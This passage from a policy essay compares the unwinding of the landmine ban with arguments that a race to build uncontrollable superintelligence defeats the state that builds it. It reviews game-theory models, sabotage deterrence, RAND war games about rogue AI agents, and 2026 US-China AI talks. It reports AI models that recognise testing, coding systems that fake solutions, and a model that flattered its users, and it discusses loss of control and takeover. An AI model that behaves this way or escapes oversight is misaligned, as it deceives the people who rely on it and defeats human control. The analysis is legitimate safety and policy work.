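In April 1996 fifteen retired American officers published an open letter to President Bill Clinton in the *New York Times*, calling a ban on landmines humane and militarily responsible. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander in the Gulf War, and David Jones, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs to whom Schelling had proposed his war game. The main argument for keeping mines was that soldiers needed them. Supporters of mines could tell a campaigner or doctor who denied this that he knew nothing about war, but they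 could not say that to Schwarzkopf. Because the signatories had retired, they also had no budget or war plan to protect and could say things that would have been awkward for a serving officer.

The letter made it easier for politicians to support a ban, but it did not persuade the Pentagon. The serving chiefs opposed a ban in 1997, and Clinton refused to sign the treaty, mainly because he wanted an exception for Korea.

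On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, but not anti-vehicle mines. Russia, China and the United States did not join. Some governments signed before their armed forces had worked out what they would lose. In Canada, which had led the campaign, a defence research study on how land forces would manage without the mines came out almost two years after the signing (Friesen, 1999).

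Finland joined only in 2012. According to BASIC, a British research group, the Finns did so despite an "overwhelming belief" that their defence depended on mines. They gave up the mines for the sake of good relations with other countries. In the sum, Finland thought B was high but S, the harm from lost support, was higher. It then destroyed about a million mines. Finnish planners had deferred to their government's foreign policy, though someone who looked only at the ladder of evidence would have concluded that they had turned against the weapon.

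### Russia's neighbours take the mines back

In November 2024 Finland's military commander called for a new look at mines. Estonia's prime minister said his country was "following the Finnish lead", SpaceWar reported. That same month President Joe Biden agreed to send American mines to Ukraine. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 in June 2025 to leave the mine-ban treaty, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also left. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026. Ukraine has not left, but it regards its obligations as "suspended" while it is fighting Russia. The treaty has no provision for such a step, according to legal experts, Canada and the United Nations.

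Finland's Foreign Ministry gives Russia's war against Ukraine as the reason for leaving the Ottawa Convention, in *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*. The defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, called mines a defensive weapon that suits Finland's terrain, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From Expendable to Indispensable"), by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, found that the most important cause of the decision was a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the fighting in Ukraine. Other causes included political changes in Finland and the United States and the state of Finland's population and economy.

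The war also produced new evidence about B. In 2023 dense Russian minefields helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive, which is evidence against the view that mines make little difference. But those fields contained many anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty permits, and Russian artillery and drones covered them, so it is unclear how much the anti-personnel mines added. Nobody has shown that mines have become less dangerous to the soldiers who lay them or the civilians who return afterwards. But leaving the treaty had become politically easier, because each government could point to others doing the same.

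Critics mostly point to the harm to civilians. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) warns of more casualties and weaker legal protection. Global Rift cites a count of at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025, the most since 2020. A government that fears invasion may accept this harm. The retired generals had been persuasive because they argued that mines endanger the army that uses them. That objection is less prominent in the current debate, and in Finland the soldier whose opinion mattered was a serving commander.

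American landmine policy has changed with the president. Barack Obama limited use of the mines to Korea in 2014, Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022 before making his exception for Ukraine. In December 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly cancelled Biden's limits and ordered a new policy. The evidence from earlier wars stayed the same throughout, so the changes had more to do with who held office than with new knowledge.

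Finland plans to spend €100 million on a million mines, about as many as it destroyed. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, reports that Finland expects to sign contracts by late 2027 and start production in 2028. Destroying the old stock did not bind later governments, but it will have left Finland without these mines for more than a decade.

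## The argument that uncontrollable AI defeats the state that builds it

Finland could judge landmines by their record in many earlier wars, but superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, has no such record. The case that it would defeat its own builder therefore rests on reasoning. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes that case in detail. It starts from the beliefs of people who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does, and argues that anyone who holds those beliefs should be afraid of the race. It doesn't try to prove that superintelligence is near or that it would escape control.

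### What decisive advantage would imply

Supporters of a race believe that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over all others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would have to come suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene in time. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since the United States could not dominate a state that can still destroy American cities. They also assume that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about survival.

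If the Chinese government believes all this, it will see an American project as a threat to its existence, and may attack data centres or chip factories before the Americans finish. It might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not understand how important superintelligence is, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, though its power supply, construction sites and staff would be hard to hide. Or the rivals might think they could win, which would mean the race was too close for anyone to have time for safety. The point about secrecy is the least certain, because a government could put a data centre inside a steelworks that already uses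 a lot of electricity.

The same assumption makes a loss of control more dangerous. An AI that could overpower every foreign army could also overpower the army of the state that built it. A sudden leap in ability would leave engineers little time to develop new control methods, and the old ones might fail on a much stronger system. A race would also draw money and researchers away from work on control. These are good reasons to think the risk would rise, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on how high.

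Even a superintelligence that obeyed its operators could damage a democracy. The company, official or agency that directed it would have the same advantage over everyone else in the country, and could stage a coup far more easily. A race would increase this danger because the builders would work fast, in secret and without asking the public.

In the sum B − H − R − S, war with a rival belongs to R, while loss of control and damage to democracy belong to H because neither depends on an enemy's response. Leaders may not count the damage to democracy, since they might expect to be in charge. For a planner who cares only about national survival, the risk of losing control is therefore what could make superintelligence self-defeating in the strict sense.

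Katzke and Futerman direct their argument at people who want superintelligence for military dominance. It does not show that a government or company racing for cheaper labour and faster growth is contradicting itself, because those goals don't require a belief in decisive advantage.

### Whether restraint can last

Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, rather than the prisoner's dilemma that many people see in an arms race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would be better off if neither did. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and races only if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither side gains by breaking it alone, but a race is stable too.

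An example with invented scores shows what the difference depends on. Winning the race is worth 10, losing it −10 and mutual restraint 0. A loss of control costs every state 100, including one that held back. If both states race, they are equally likely to win. The chance of losing control is 10 per cent if one state races and 15 per cent if both do. The average results for a state are:

racing alone = 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−100) = −1

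holding back alone = 0.90 × (−10) + 0.10 × (−100) = −19

both racing = 0.85 × 0 + 0.15 × (−100) = −15

A state that trusts its rival compares 0 with −1 and holds back. A state that expects its rival to race compares −15 with −19 and races too. Other estimates of the risk change the choice:

| Chance of losing control (one racing / both racing) | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both racing | Best choice |
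|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 7.5% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −7.5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 10% / 15% | −1 | −19 | −15 | Do what the rival does |
| 20% / 30% | −12 | −28 | −30 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

Only the middle row is a trust dilemma. With these scores, and if the risk is always 50 per cent higher when both states race than when only one does, a trust dilemma exists only when the risk from a single racer is between about 9 and 17 per cent. Below that range, a state would race even if its rival held back, and above it, a state would hold back even if its rival raced. Whether states face a trust dilemma therefore depends on how high their leaders believe the risk from a single racer to be. Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate that risk.

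The risk a state believes it faces also determines how much it must trust its rival. If it puts the risk at 10 per cent, holding back gains it one point if the rival also holds back and loses it four if the rival races, so it should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the rival will too. At 15 per cent, it needs to be only about 13 per cent sure. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their argument with scores of 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one races. On those scores, being 11 per cent sure is enough, which is why they can say that inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

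They also describe a case in which building superintelligence is rational. In it, American leaders are about to build superintelligence and see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If they stop, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, and they consider Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. They will go ahead unless an agreement can bring the chance that China builds it below 10 per cent.

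Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, reaches a gloomier conclusion about AI. A version revised in November 2026 includes a computer-checked proof that if each side always scores higher by racing, and all would still be better off if everyone held back, then a race is the only stable outcome of a single round. The proof takes the scores as given, and Dasdan applies it to AI only where they meet those conditions, as in the top row of the table. The disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is about what the real scores are.

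If trust is the problem, inspections might help, but inspectors checking that a state is keeping an agreement may also learn its military secrets. Inspections work best when a technology's military form looks different from its civilian form and the economy does not depend on the technology. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no industry would rely on it yet. They admit that such a project could become harder to detect if developers learned to train these systems on less hardware or across many sites.

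They took those two tests from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who are more pessimistic about AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable. Their doubt about arms control is hard to dismiss even for superintelligence, because companies improve AI step by step and sell the results along the way, so an inspector would have trouble saying when a commercial product became a bid for dominance.

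### Sabotage by rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, put less faith in agreements. They argue that militaries want the abilities a pause would forbid, and that a treaty without inspections or force behind it would fail. But they expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance, and think the threat of sabotage will deter states from trying. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

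Rivals could begin by spying on a project, then bribe insiders to corrupt its training data or hack its chips to make them fail more often. They could then attack its power and cooling, and finally fire missiles at its data centres. Burying the data centres would not solve the problem. By one estimate, construction would take three to five times as long as usual and the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike during the work.

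This is mainly an argument about retaliation. Sabotage takes away B, and any fighting that follows adds to R, but the deterrent lasts only while rivals can find and reach the project. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller lists threats of retaliation among ways a state could protect its AI projects from attack. If such threats worked, they would deter the saboteurs and leave the state free to continue the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors see a similar danger in fortified data centres and suggest that states agree not to build them, much as the 1972 treaty limited missile defences.

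Hendrycks and colleagues also address H, writing that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people let AI systems take over AI research entirely and run it at full speed. Leaders might still accept a risk of more than 10 per cent because they thought falling behind would be worse. The paper's authors contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb and would accept at most three chances in a million that the first test would set fire to the atmosphere.

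In the worked example, a state that can race alone accepts a risk of up to 9 per cent, about 30,000 times Compton's limit, because losing control is scored as only ten times as bad as losing to a rival. The state's limit would match Compton's only if losing control counted as a loss of about 3.3 million points instead of 100. A leader who judged human extinction to be that bad would refuse to race even before experts agreed on the odds.

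### Whether engineers can keep control

Someone who favours going ahead can accept all this and answer that the risk is small, because engineers design AI systems, test them before release and learn from each generation. If they could cut the risk to 1 per cent, racing alone would score 8.9. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed society without becoming independent of it.

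The record of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, only partly supports this view. In 2026 these models usually did what their operators asked, even on long tasks with little supervision. But in tests and a few public incidents, models went beyond what their operators had allowed. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer (2026) rejects the idea that AI systems are turning against people but accepts that they pose risks.

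If an AI model behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested, its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's safety policy lists an AI's awareness of being evaluated or monitored among the abilities that could contribute to a loss of control.

We can't estimate the percentage in the worked example from either the good record or the failures, because developers can test only the systems they have. The percentage concerns a system strong enough to defeat armies, which a state would build in a hurry. Decisive advantage also requires a sudden leap, which makes it less likely that engineers can learn from each generation as hoped. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody could repeatedly test the later stages of runaway AI research without risking the disaster itself.

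### A careful leader against a reckless rival

The case for racing is strongest when the rival is more careless and will not stop. Suppose a careful state has a 3 per cent chance of losing control and its rival 20 per cent. The careful state scores 6.7 on average if it races and stays so far ahead that the rival gives up, but −28 if it holds back and the rival builds the AI. A leader who believed those figures would consider restraint irresponsible. A long lead would also give the careful state time to work on safety.

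However, leaders may not use their lead in this way. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of the change, but he also blames competition. He describes coding systems that produced what looked like a solution but did not solve the problem, and notes that OpenAI had to withdraw a version of one model that flattered its users.

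In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason. She thinks the greatest danger comes during the long period when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Faster and more open progress would shorten that period, and advanced AI could help leaders foresee how a crisis might develop. She admits that a state could lose out by revealing its progress if a rival kept its own secret. If she is right, speed reduces R, the danger of war through miscalculation. It does not reduce H, and Brundage's evidence suggests that haste would increase it.

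### How large the prize would be

James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI would free any state from the fear of nuclear attack. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its weapons in one attempt, which it could not rehearse under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. It could even choose among its plans by tossing a coin, and an AI would lack the information to predict the result.

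If Fearon is right, states have less to gain from racing. If winning and losing were worth only 5 and −5, a state that could race alone should accept a risk of less than 5 per cent, instead of 9. But an AI that cannot defeat a nuclear power is also less dangerous to its owner, so Fearon's argument weakens Katzke and Futerman's claim that a loss of control would by definition threaten the state's survival. Fearon says he has no considered view on the danger from AI that acts on its own. He worries more that AI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons. Mueller adds that governments act on what they believe, so a leader who wrongly expected a decisive weapon might still race, or attack a rival who seemed close to having one.

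Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but question how quickly, because they think people and organisations will set the pace more than the technology does. An army has to buy equipment, retrain its officers and rewrite its doctrine before an AI system can help it win battles. If their view holds for armed forces, rivals will have time to catch up and operators will have time to notice mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to prepare society to withstand AI's failures. They treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as only one defence among several.

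War can speed up organisations, however. Dasdan cites the fighting in Ukraine, where both sides rapidly expanded their production and use of drones while diplomats were still discussing rules for such weapons. Slow adoption also offers little protection if an AI can do harm through computer networks without an army adopting it.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private firms lead its development and that software is hard to detect. Governments also have no shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly as a source of warnings. After the Second World War the United States proposed international control of atomic energy,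 and Soviet leaders refused because they thought the plan would preserve the American lead. An American proposal to halt AI while the United States was ahead could meet the same suspicion. Hatz also cites a study of the Manhattan Project that concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even under wartime secrecy, leaving little time for safety work before rivals caught up.

AI's civilian value makes it harder to give up than any weapon in this history. The United States lost very little when Nixon gave up germ weapons, but a country that gave up AI would lose medical research, software and economic growth. Katzke and Futerman avoid this objection by asking states to give up only superintelligence. Their proposal then depends on whether states can tell superintelligence apart from the products that lead up to it.

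A defence minister can cancel a weapon the army owns, but the government can stop a private company only with a law and the will to enforce it. The company also earns the revenue from a more capable system while the whole country bears the risk, so its directors may judge a project profitable even when it would be self-defeating for the state.

Failures of control may also be easier to repair than the failures of gas or nuclear weapons. Engineers cannot change the wind or stop soot from absorbing sunlight, but they can try to fix an AI that ignores its instructions. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a company might lose control of a program that handles its orders but still be able to shut it down.

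Repair is possible only while people keep that higher level of control. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that after losing control of rapidly improving AI, nobody could go back to a safer version. They also describe a slower loss of control, in which companies and armies hand over one decision after another to AI because each step saves time, until switching the systems off would be too disruptive. No accident would force planners to reconsider along the way.

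The risk is also harder to measure. Scientists who disagree about nuclear winter can compare their models with the smoke from real wildfires, but researchers have nothing comparable to observe for an AI that could overpower its builders.

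## How governments have responded to the AI argument, 2025–2026

Nobody can yet observe an AI that could overpower its builders, but researchers can ask officials to imagine one. RAND, whose war games once made nuclear weapons look useful in Vietnam, has built a series of exercises that do this. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments also discussed the dangers of AI at summits. Officials of both countries now say publicly that people must stay in control of AI, while the countries compete to lead in it.

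### An attack by nobody

RAND runs a series of role-playing exercises called Day After AGI. One common definition of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. In the American version, ten to sixteen people usually play the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. They hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and discuss what to recommend. Then they learn of a new development, which usually makes the crisis worse, and discuss it again.

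When the first results came out in October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND wrote that the team had run 52 sessions with nine scenarios. He described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's researchers expect the US government to make AI policy mainly in response to crises, so they want to know what officials would need during one.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Players first learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks have hit other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, investigators find that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) launched the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun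 to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

What the players recommended depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
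| AI agents that nobody controls | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. If officials wrongly blamed China for an accident, they might start a war with the country whose help they needed most. In the sum B − H − R − S, this would add R, the harm from an enemy's reply, to H, the harm the AI had already caused, so a loss of control could lead to much more harm than the AI did itself.

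Players found some measures worth taking whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical systems and isolating suspect data centres. But they doubted that the government could do much, because it did not know enough about which systems were exposed and would need help from the machines' manufacturers, some of them foreign. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second half.

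In every session, players wanted to attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted a private channel to China, set up before any crisis. In every session, at least some players responded to the AI-caused disaster by wanting plans to rapidly develop new AI to defend computer networks.

Smith and colleagues list the capabilities and plans that players asked for, and the list does not include a limit on building dangerous AI. This is weaker evidence of officials' views than it may seem, because RAND asked players how to respond to a disaster that had already happened, and the scenario did not establish who had built the agents. Players could think of them as a foreign enemy rather than as an American project that had turned on its owner. To test the argument that uncontrollable AI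 is self-defeating, researchers would have to tell players that their own country's system had escaped, then ask whether to continue the programme that produced it.

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those took part in the same session. The serving officials were mostly civil servants, with several military officers. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Findings common to all four sessions are therefore better evidence of how policy analysts think than of how policymakers do.

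Smith and colleagues also did not compare players' opinions before and after the game, which was not designed to measure changes in belief. At the end, the facilitator asked players to look back at their first recommendations, but a player may regret a recommendation without changing their mind about whether to build the technology. Proud Prophet had the same weakness in 1983, although two of the people who would have advised on a real war took part in it.

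### What players wanted when China was ahead

Another scenario, Two Moonshots, dealt more directly with whether to race. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six sessions of it in another *Infinite Potential* report. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. A leading American company then announces that it has passed a threshold it considers to be AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

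Players often wanted to help American companies with investment and looser energy rules, and discussed giving them access to secret government data. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI development or countering China's, while those more concerned with safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

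Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects the first superintelligence to bring decisive advantage should fear a race, because a rival would have good reason to attack first. The players in Two Moonshots who believed that AGI would give the first country an advantage mostly saw this as a reason to hurry instead. They favoured a more aggressive response, even one that bypassed the government's normal procedures. Their position was not exactly the one that Katzke and Futerman criticise, because a first-mover advantage need not be decisive.

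Players also could not reliably check whether China's timetable was realistic or whether the American company had built what it claimed, although their decisions depended on these claims. They wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself. Without that ability, it would have to leave much of the judgement to the company, which was asking for money.

### Cabinets that had paid for the problem

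In 2026 RAND Europe ran similar exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, together with the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that each session had 15 to 20 officials, for a total of 45 to 60. The results are therefore better evidence of how officials react than those from the American sessions of Robot Insurgency.

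The officials played cabinet members whose government had backed and funded an AI model called FlowGPT, which criminals were using for cyberattacks on a large scale. In the second half of the exercise, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government could pressure the first company, but not the people who already had copies of the second model.

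To act against FlowGPT's developer, the government would have had to admit a mistake and damage a company it regarded as a national asset. The officials had no independent way to test the model, so they had to rely on the developer's own assessment of the risks. They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree beforehand on what would count as one.

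FlowGPT obeyed its users, so the exercise did not test how officials would respond to a loss of control. But it suggests why a state might be slow to conclude that its own AI was harming it. Military services have tended to discount evidence against weapons they had built their plans around. In this exercise the cabinet had a similar stake in the model, and the best information about the model's faults came from the company that sold it.

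### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

President Donald Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The agreements on AI came out of trade talks. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations just before the Washington meeting (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used these meetings to work on a channel for warnings about AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

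The White House published the results late on 25 September, and the Chinese State Council followed the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match closely but not completely:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
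| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not use it. The Trump administration applies the term to AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence in Katzke and Futerman's sense.

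Neither government has said what kind of incident would call for a warning, or what the warning would have to contain. These details affect how useful the channel can be. Suppose that after a large cyberattack American officials think it equally likely that China attacked on purpose and that it lost control of a system. When asked, Chinese officials deny having attacked. A government that had suffered an accident would always deny attacking, but one that had attacked might also deny it nine times in ten. The denial therefore raises the probability of an accident only from 50 to 53 per cent.

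An early warning would be much more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that a government would send one after 60 per cent of accidents and a false one before 5 per cent of deliberate attacks. A warning would then raise the probability of an accident to 92 per cent. The two sides would therefore need to agree in advance to report failures early, which would be hard because governments dislike admitting accidents. Soviet officials, for example, blamed the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk on bad meat for more than a decade.

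The players in Robot Insurgency had wanted such a channel a year earlier. There is no evidence that they influenced Bessent, and the idea was already familiar from Cold War hotlines.

### Whether the dialogue has met

On 28 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, said China was ready to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue. In the same answer, reported by Xinhua, he stressed the central role of the United Nations. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Guo's colleague Mao Ning when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She referred the reporter to the Chinese department in charge, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

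On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due and noted that neither government had said who would staff the warning channel.

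It is unclear whether the dialogue met before the end of November. Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither Xinhua's report of their meeting nor press accounts of Bessent's remarks the next day mention a separate session. Both governments had called the November talks the "next" exchange, so they apparently counted the September discussions as the first.

### Shenzhen and the military understanding

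In Shenzhen, Xi said that China and the United States should work together against the dangers of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This is close to the argument about uncontrollable AI, though Xi did not name any kind of system that China would refuse to build.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said that he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also rejected global rules, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as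 Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he did so because he thought regulation could hold back innovation. A leader can consistently accept a few arrangements with one rival while refusing rules for everyone, but Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

On 20 November Bessent described a further understanding in a television interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave two versions. In the first, people "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, a person must be involved only before any "major military operation" begins. The second is much weaker, because an officer could approve an operation once, then let an AI system choose hundreds of targets, and still comply.

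Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Even the broader version would do little about an AI that nobody can control, because a rule that a person must approve each attack works only if the AI waits for approval. It mainly reduces the risk that an obedient system starts a war by mistake and brings retaliation. The danger that an AI stops obeying depends on much earlier decisions by engineers and governments about what to build and how to test it.

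### Continued competition

Bessent saw no contradiction between the military understanding and the race for AI. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is the argument that a careful leader should stay ahead of a reckless rival. Berkowitz notes that Trump has described beating China as what matters most in AI.

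Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. The most advanced chip China could still buy under licence was the H200, which Bessent called Nvidia's second tier. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips.

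These restrictions may slow Chinese development and so give American companies more time for safety work. They also give Chinese officials a reason to distrust American talk of shared dangers, much as Kosygin distrusted McNamara's 1967 proposal to limit missile defences.

On the ladder of evidence, which runs from public speeches up to destroyed stockpiles, nearly all the signs of restraint are near the bottom:

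| Evidence | Place on the ladder | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Xi on human control, Trump on guardrails | Public speech | Both leaders see some advantage in sounding careful |
| The understanding on military decisions | Public speech by one side; doctrine if armed forces write it into their orders | The US government wants to be seen limiting autonomous attacks |
| The dialogue and the warning channel | A published agreement, worth little more than a speech until people staff it | Both governments see some risk of misreading an incident |
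| RAND's exercises | Closest to private documents, although the players were acting parts | Players want better defences, plans and information |
| American chip restrictions | Closest to budgets, because American companies may lose sales | The United States will pay to slow its rival's AI |

The costliest measure in the table is evidence of competition, because it limits China's AI while leaving American companies free to continue developing theirs. The table shows no government giving up an AI capability of its own because it feared losing control.

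But private papers might show more. In spring 1969, Melvin Laird wrote to Henry Kissinger about his doubts over biological weapons. An outsider could not have known this at the time, and Nixon gave up those weapons within seven months. If an American or Chinese official wrote a similar letter about AI in 2026, historians may not see it for decades.

### A treasury secretary and few soldiers

Bessent became the main American spokesman on AI talks with China because the talks grew out of trade negotiations he was already conducting. He has direct access to the president, whereas Matthew Meselson had to go through a friend. But a treasury secretary has no special authority on what an AI system would do in war. No general or defence official appears in the reports of his remarks on military decisions, although the armed forces would have to carry out any understanding on such decisions.

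ChinaTechNews.com reports that prominent people in technology and politics increasingly called for stricter regulation in the weeks before the September agreement. AI executives know the systems best, but they also profit from selling them, so critics can easily dismiss their warnings as marketing, and their reassurances are hard to trust. RAND's researchers have less to gain from either. RAND paid for Robot Insurgency with its own income and gifts, some from donors who have long supported work on the dangers of AI. Smith and colleagues state that donors had no influence on the findings. A sceptical officer might still want to hear the warning from somebody who had commanded troops.

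In 1996, retired commanders such as Norman Schwarzkopf publicly supported a ban on antipersonnel landmines. Officers have taken part in RAND's AI games, but the reports do not name them or separate their views from those of civilian players. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the officers saw the rogue agents as a new enemy or as a warning about their own side's plans.

Even less is known about who makes the argument inside the Chinese government. Mao Ning referred the question about the dialogue to the department in charge but did not name the department.
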